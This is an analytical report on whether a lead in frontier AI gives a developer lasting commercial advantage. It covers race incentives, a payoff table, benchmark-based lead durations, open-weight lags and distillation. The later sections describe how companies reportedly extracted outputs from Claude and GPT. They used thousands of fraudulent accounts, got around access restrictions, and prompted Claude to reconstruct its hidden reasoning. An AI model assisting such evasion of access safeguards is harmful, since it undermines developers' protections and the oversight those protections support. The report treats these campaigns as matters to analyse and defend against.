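# Whether a lead in frontier AI brings lasting commercial advantage

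## The claim that holding back costs a developer market share

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build such models and sell access to them. According to a familiar argument, a developer that pauses to check its model for dangers loses customers to developers that do not pause, so each presses on even though all would prefer that everybody held back. Holding back, or restraint, means delaying, limiting or refusing development, release or sale for the sake of safety, at possible commercial cost.

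Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* made this argument in 2019. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation, its expected place in the race rises and its competitors' places fall, which gives them a reason to cut the same spending. The paper also asks why drug companies don't all behave this way, since they too benefit from launching early. The most plausible explanation it offers is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. On this view, the pressure to race depends on the incentives in a particular market.

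Developers now make this argument themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly.

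A company that doesn't want to hold back has an obvious interest in saying that its rivals leave it no choice. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Amodei (2026) argues that commercial incentives spur a "race to the bottom", and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), one of the essay's sharper critics, agrees about the incentives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* says the race for market share and investors' cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and adds that Anthropic is winning it.

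### The prisoner's dilemma and its payoff

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

An example with invented numbers shows the working parts. Two companies share a market worth 100 a year. Checking a model properly costs 10. A company that skips the checks develops four times as fast, and the two companies divide the market in proportion to their speed, a rule taken from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). Skipping the checks also brings a 30% chance of an accident that wipes out the careless company's takings. The expected results are these:

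| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 56 |
| **A races** | A gets 56, B gets 10 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B holds back, A gets 40 by holding back or 56 by racing. If B races, A gets 10 by holding back or 35 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 35 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had held back.

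Most of this comes from the assumption that a lone racer takes 80 of the market's 100. If the racer took only 52, with the accident risk and the cost of checking unchanged, racing against a restrained rival would bring in about 36, less than the 40 from restraint. Restraint against a racer would bring in 38, more than the 35 from joining the race. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. On these numbers, racing is better in both cases only if a lone racer takes more than 57 of the 100.

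So the dilemma rests on the premise that getting ahead wins enough business, for long enough, to outweigh the costs and risks of racing. Theorists usually take this for granted. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Even then, they find that racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome from which neither firm gains by departing alone) when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. The wish for mutual restraint is better supported. If everyone slows together, relative positions stay the same, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, and nobody loses share. This holds only among those who take part, since a developer outside the agreement could still pick up customers.

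The technology analyst Benedict Evans told a conference in May 2025 that AI labs had no "moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors, except access to capital. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that models had become commodities and that companies would compete mainly on the products built on top of them. If that is right, a lead in the model itself should not earn a developer much for long. Falling behind could still hurt a developer, though, because customers who regard suppliers as interchangeable can easily leave.

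Amodei raises the other objection, though he still calls the race to the bottom "very real". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes job candidates who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then took more interest in the practice. He writes that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the table, this would raise the 10 that a company gets for holding back while the other races. The 2020 race model includes a harsher version of this effect, in which customers find out, with some probability, that a fast company skipped its precautions and then refuse its product altogether.

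The table also covers only money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against other considerations. For Anthropic, these include its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The legal duty doesn't establish how much weight that purpose carries when sales are at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

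### Customers and the larger prize

Market share is one possible reason to race. Another is the hope of controlling transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is about this second motive. It discusses parties, presumably the United States and China, that place enormous value on being first to superintelligence, and officials who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse.

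*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that rewards the two motives separately. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step forward of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, and each collects a payoff. From the fifth round on, each round has a 0.2 probability of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins an additional prize, which is split if there is a tie. A company that finishes behind still keeps the payoffs it has collected.

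Sales behave like the payoffs that arrive round by round. A company that is ahead for a week gets a week's worth of extra sales, and how far ahead it is probably matters too. With the prize, all that counts is who is in front at one particular moment, and a lead of a day would do. Evidence that customers drift back within a month would therefore weaken the commercial reason to race and leave the other reason where it was. (The prize has its own doubters. *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests that winner-take-all thinking may prove mistaken if several developers arrive at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery make the technology impossible to monopolize.)

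In practice, companies mix the two motives. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. That is a commercial argument for pursuing the same capability that the other motive is about.

### Who sells frontier models, and how they charge

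Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, take in the most money. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50% (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Both figures came out when good results would help attract investors, as Anthropic was preparing its share sale and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

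More recent figures are for run-rate revenue, which You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, define as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. They put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's, based on press reports, at $65 billion by the end of July. By late November, the commentator Michael Parekh put Anthropic's at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion (Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparing the two). A run rate overstates annual revenue if the latest month was unusually good and understates it if sales keep climbing.

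Google sells its Gemini models through its cloud business and builds them into its consumer products. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had pursued business customers early, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" now that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer. These developers earn money mainly by running the models for customers who don't want to run them themselves.

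Sellers charge for AI models in three main ways. Companies pay per token (a short word or part of one) to use a model through an API, the interface that lets their software call it. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot or a coding tool, although Parekh notes that most people who use AI every day don't pay for it. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models alongside the computing and storage that businesses already buy from them, and add the charge to the same bill.

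The mix of customers differs a good deal between sellers. Axios credits Anthropic's position to its business customers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put those customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them on contracts above $1 million a year. PitchBook, which sells data to investors, wrote this in June, before Anthropic had published its accounts. "Losing customers" can mean that a customer who pays by the token sends the next request elsewhere, that a subscriber leaves at the end of the month, or that a large company with a signed contract leaves, which may take longer.

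### What a lead is worth

A lead is how many weeks or months one developer's best model is ahead of a rival's. People who say that a lead brings an "advantage" may mean a better model, more customers, more profit, or a stronger position in the next round of development.

Capability, revenue and profit don't necessarily rise together. Parekh's comparison in November gave the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI the same capability score, 174, though Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $11 billion higher. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter, which leaves roughly $1.8 billion of its $16.8 billion in revenue. By Parekh's count, Anthropic has also committed to buying $895 billion worth of computing power, and OpenAI $750 billion. Those commitments may help the companies build their next models, but the companies will also have to pay for them.

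Restraint does not always use up a lead. A developer that is eight weeks ahead and spends six of them on extra tests still releases first. Restraint can also lose a developer sales without shrinking its lead. Anthropic would not agree to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now warns investors that the resulting dispute could make customers delay or forgo purchases. Those customers would be leaving over politics, even though no competitor had a better model.

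For the commercial part of the argument, the value of a lead is a sum of three terms:

**Value of a lead = (duration × extra profit while ahead) + (customers who stay afterwards × their later profit) + (help in winning the next lead)**

The first term is the extra profit the developer earns before its rivals catch up, or the difference between what it earns while ahead and what it would have earned if level with them. A company can have huge sales but very little extra profit if most of its customers would have bought from it anyway.

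The second term depends on stickiness, the fraction of the customers or spending won during a lead that remains after rivals catch up. It also depends on what those customers are worth by then, since prices may have dropped once several similar models are on sale. Stickiness complicates the argument for racing, because a pause causes a large and lasting loss only if customers leave readily and then stay with the rival. If customers move easily, a developer that pauses loses them quickly but can also win them back quickly. If they hardly move, it keeps most of its customers and misses the newcomers who choose their first supplier during the pause.

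The third term covers how a lead helps with the developer's next model. A lead can bring in money for computing power, records of how people use the product, staff who want to work at the frontier, or an AI system that speeds up the developer's own research. The term amounts to the value of another lead, multiplied by how much the present lead improves the odds of getting it. If that improvement is close to zero, a developer that loses its lead loses only some weeks' extra profit and a few customers. If it is large, a developer that held back once could still be at a disadvantage several models later.

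## How long a lead in capability lasts

The value of a lead depends first on how long it lasts, and measuring that requires a way to tell when one model has overtaken another. No single test works for long, because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

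The calculation borrows from exam statistics. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs in order to score 50%, and a slope, meaning how steeply scores rise around that point. Each model gets one capability number. Epoch then fits all these numbers together so that they reproduce the actual scores as closely as possible:

**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

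Epoch AI's capability index ranks a model that scores 60% on a very hard benchmark above one that scores 60% on an easy one. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

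### Time at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The 17 models that followed it in Epoch AI's count, which runs to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead among them was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

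That is only partly right, because many of the new leaders came from the same company as the old one. Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 also show 17 changes at the top, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, and in eight of them OpenAI overtook itself. A company that beats its own record hasn't lost its lead. Counting successive leaders from one developer as a single stay gives a shorter list:

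| Developer | Took the lead with | Date | Days until a rival passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
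| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 |

After GPT-4, the median stay for a developer was about eleven weeks, and OpenAI had three stays of six to seven months.

A model counts as the new leader here if it beats the previous best score by any margin. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by about 0.3 points and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, although each of those scores could be off by three points or more. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

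The lead in autumn 2026 was much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index on November 9, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it by November 17, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable 5.2 therefore held first place alone for eight days at most, even though the trend line Epoch fitted in September would not have reached 174 until spring 2027. Epoch recalculates its scores as new results come in, so part of the jump may come from changes in the scale.

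### Time behind the leader

A company can hold first place for six months without being six months ahead. OpenAI led from December 2025 to June 2026. Its GPT-5.2 Pro reached a score of 155.07 on December 11, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, scored 154.98. By a strict count, Anthropic was eight weeks behind. If a tenth of a point doesn't matter, it was hardly behind at all, because OpenAI's next improvement came out on the same day as Opus 4.6.

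This backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if both developers improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leader is at 160 and gains 14 points a year, while the follower is at 152 and gains 10. The leader passed 152 about seven months ago, but the follower will need almost ten months to reach 160.

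The forward-looking gap matters more to the value of a lead, because it is how long the developer will still have something its rival can't offer. It is also much harder to know, since it depends on models that don't exist yet. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both gaps for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026 and had an estimated score of 161 points. The trend for Chinese models as a group reached that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview,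 while Moonshot's own trend gave a gap of about eight and a half months. Both estimates are well above the backward-looking gap.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

A customer who finds an open-weight model good enough doesn't need to pay the leading developer. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a while in 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the leading closed model. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch estimated an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is weak evidence that the lead is growing, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

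The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take almost seven months to cover (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years), but Epoch reports four months.

Most of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Under its generous rule, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

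About a month of the difference remains, probably because the conversion assumes steady progress, while progress actually comes in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model when it came out on April 20, 2026, with 151.6 points on the scores Epoch was using in May. The leading closed model had passed that level on November 18, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the distance to the leader grew from 6.1 points to 7.8. Converted at 14 points a year, the gap grew from about five months to more than six and a half, although it grew by only three days when measured from November 18.

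Benchmarks clearly show a leading model to be better than today's best open-weight model only if the leading model is less than about four months old. The open-weight model has probably matched the leading models of about six months ago.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap in Epoch AI's count ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but their lag is much longer than that of open-weight models in general. This is partly because the Chinese comparison treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, which is usually stricter than the 5% rule. The general figure up to 2025 also includes American open-weight models such as Meta's. On scaling01's numbers, Kimi K3's lag was near the short end of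 the Chinese range.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in summer 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

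The lower end of AISI's range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding and exploiting a weakness. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. But if the pattern holds in other fields, a leader keeps its advantage longest on long jobs. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

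### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers can train a model on the kinds of questions in a public benchmark, and sometimes on the questions themselves. Makers of open-weight models seem to do this more than makers of closed ones. In 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep to themselves, compared with 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks. These figures cover 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, and measure the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it.

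The figure from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions don't always work as well as the originals. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look further ahead than they were. Neither problem obviously accounts for a difference this large, and Epoch thinks its own four-month estimate may be too low.

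Public rankings also leave out models that developers have not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, though scaling01 isn't certain it was the same version the company announced in April. The first model of that class to go on general sale, Fable 5, came out on June 9, fifteen weeks after the February date. Rivals have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies knows who is ahead internally or by how much. A developer makes no sales from an unreleased model but can already use it to build the next one.

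The measured length of a lead depends on the index. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the ECI, but scaling01 calculates that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company. Although scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability, it describes the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which may matter more to a customer. The Intelligence Index gives heavy weight to coding and to tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself. Developers can train for those, so the index may overstate Kimi K3's capability.

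A developer's precautions can lower its model's test scores. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests, and when Artificial Analysis tested it, about 8% of the tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers who used the API got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try.

Some leads cover only one kind of work. Earlier in the autumn, GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee split the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. A company that wanted a model to write code had little reason to consider OpenAI the leader.

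Models with equal scores can differ in the same way. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on the ECI in November, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found them quite different on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and they described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research and built the benchmark. Hong gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. A buyer with similar work would presumably still need someone to check or finish it, whichever model was ahead.

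## How followers catch up, including by distillation

The first company to build something new pays for all the experiments that failed along the way. Followers can avoid part of that cost by reading the leader's published papers, hiring its former employees, and building on open-weight models. Computing also gets cheaper, so repeating a training run costs less than the original did. Sometimes followers gain just from knowing that something is possible, because they can spend money on it with less fear of failure. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

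Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team built something similar to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team had little more than an outline of the design, and its version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also spread quickly. Several other developers had their own within months of the first one, OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

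*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance and the others then work out what it did. On the paper's benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents.

Leaders can use most of these routes too. A leader can read a follower's papers and hire its staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore doubts that ordinary copying helps a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power very much. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps the company with the weaker model.

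### How distillation works

In the original distillation method, from 2015, a small model learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to every possible output, not just the larger model's final answer. API customers can't do this because they don't get the full set of probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use "distillation" for the simpler practice of collecting text from a stronger model and training a weaker one to produce similar text. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

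The author of that newsletter, Nathan Lambert, has worked on the open-weight Olmo models and so has a stake in the subject. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* covers most of the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses tasks, perhaps a million of them. Finding good ones is now often the hardest part.
2. The stronger model does the tasks, and the developer saves its answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. Lambert considers answers without the reasoning very hard to train on.
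3. The developer throws out the bad answers. A strong model can do some of this grading if it has a marking scheme.
4. The weaker model learns to predict the remaining text. It picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.
5. The developer improves the model by reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks itself, and training reinforces whatever led to success.

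The first four steps can be cheap. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens in July 2026 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), so 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million at that price.

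The saving stops at the fifth step, reinforcement learning. Most of the computing there goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts can't replace.

DeepSeek's results with R1 give some idea of what transfers. It distilled R1 into several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Here are R1 and three of the smaller models on two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science:

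| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models as small as 7 billion parameters did almost as well on the easier mathematics, but not on the competition problems or the science questions. The science test, GPQA, gives four options per question, so the smallest model scored not far above guessing. Small distilled models also tend to be poor at recalling facts. Size is less of a limitation for a follower such as Moonshot, whose models are as large as many of the leaders'.

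Models that only imitate have trouble with long tasks, whatever their size. They have learned from the situations their teacher gets into, and their own mistakes lead them into different ones. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, shows how the errors add up. If an imitator has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so somewhere in a ten-step task and a 63% chance in a hundred-step task. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to recover from its own errors, but the follower has to pay for that training itself. Imitators' trouble with long tasks would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

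The best model is not always the best teacher for distillation. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to distill from the strongest models, and that a smaller model often works better. Researchers have also seen cases where training on a teacher's outputs made the student worse.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Anyone could download it and read its reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden for o1. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier research and trial runs. A later account put the cost of the reinforcement learning at $294,000. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is close to a guess.

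OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Just Security counts three leading American developers that reported large-scale copying that month.

The most detailed complaint was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these accusations, and it also used the post to argue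 for export controls on chips.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, cites a second disclosure by Anthropic, in June, of 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported that by September Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. All of them are Anthropic's own counts.

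Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the complaints. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models they copied, along with Claude and GPT. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

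Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the main test case in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's largest model. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 points out that the 35 included no serious mathematics benchmark. On one such benchmark, FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the median model on Artificial Analysis' tests, and produced them at less than half the speed of Fable 5.

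The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert, writing in August, thought Fable 5 had probably played no part, because Anthropic had put it on sale only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. MiniMax's quick switch shows a company can start collecting data from a new model at once, and Moonshot could perhaps have added some late in training. But the agencies give no figure for K3, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

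Their account of R1 also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 among the source models for R1 and DeepSeek's V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain why it is listed, but it can't have helped DeepSeek catch up in January 2025.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' AI development. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an AI researcher, argues instead that Chinese developers wouldn't slow down much without outputs from frontier models, though it accepts that these are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies, since large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

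The estimates behind these views rest on little evidence. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach roughly similar capability with several times less computing power. Distilling R1 into Qwen took several times less computing power on one science benchmark, and at least a hundred times less on an easier mathematics benchmark. Single benchmarks exaggerate the benefit, so Epoch AI also looked at broader results. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Voters preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller distilled version, GPT-5 mini, only 56% of the time.

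If the saving is fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train as if it had four tenths. That would help a great deal but still leave the company well behind.

Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the equivalent training set for Olmo 3. He agrees that this much data could noticeably improve a model, but doesn't think it was crucial or that its effect is easy to express as months of catching up. He also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distillation should still help most when a developer enters a field where it has little of its own to build on.

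The timing gives the agencies' account only limited support. On the ECI, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP read these approximate figures from a chart. Most of the narrowing came before late 2024, the agencies' earliest date for the large campaigns, and the gap widened again while those campaigns were under way. SCSP warns that the convergence doesn't establish its cause.

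According to scaling01, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but so could training aimed at well-known benchmarks, or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead.

None of these works compares a model trained with a rival's outputs to the same model trained without them, and settling how much distillation helps followers would require that comparison. Distillation probably shortens leads, but there is little evidence that leads would last a year again if it stopped.

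### What the leaders' defences cost them

A developer can hide its model's reasoning or show only a summary. Taboga notes that this makes copying more expensive but not ordinary use. But customers then can't check how the model reached an answer. Google made this change to Gemini, probably because it feared distillation, after researchers had begun building on the visible reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because Anthropic found that DeepSeek had been getting Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

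OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of GPT and Claude. Such terms work best against companies that are easy to sue. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which legally used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model but could not have done the same with GPT or Claude. Sequoia is an investor and presumably wants the companies it backs to have more freedom to train on other models' outputs. Even so, the American leaders turn away paying customers under this rule, and some of those customers train on a Chinese model's outputs instead.

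Anthropic cites national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and so gives up a very large market. The lost sales are hard to estimate because resellers supply some of that demand through networks of false accounts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational users, security researchers and start-ups, since people setting up false accounts most often posed as one of these. The stricter checks also make it harder for honest applicants to get access, and some of them would have become large customers.

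The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers and doesn't know why. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards that would spare legitimate customers.

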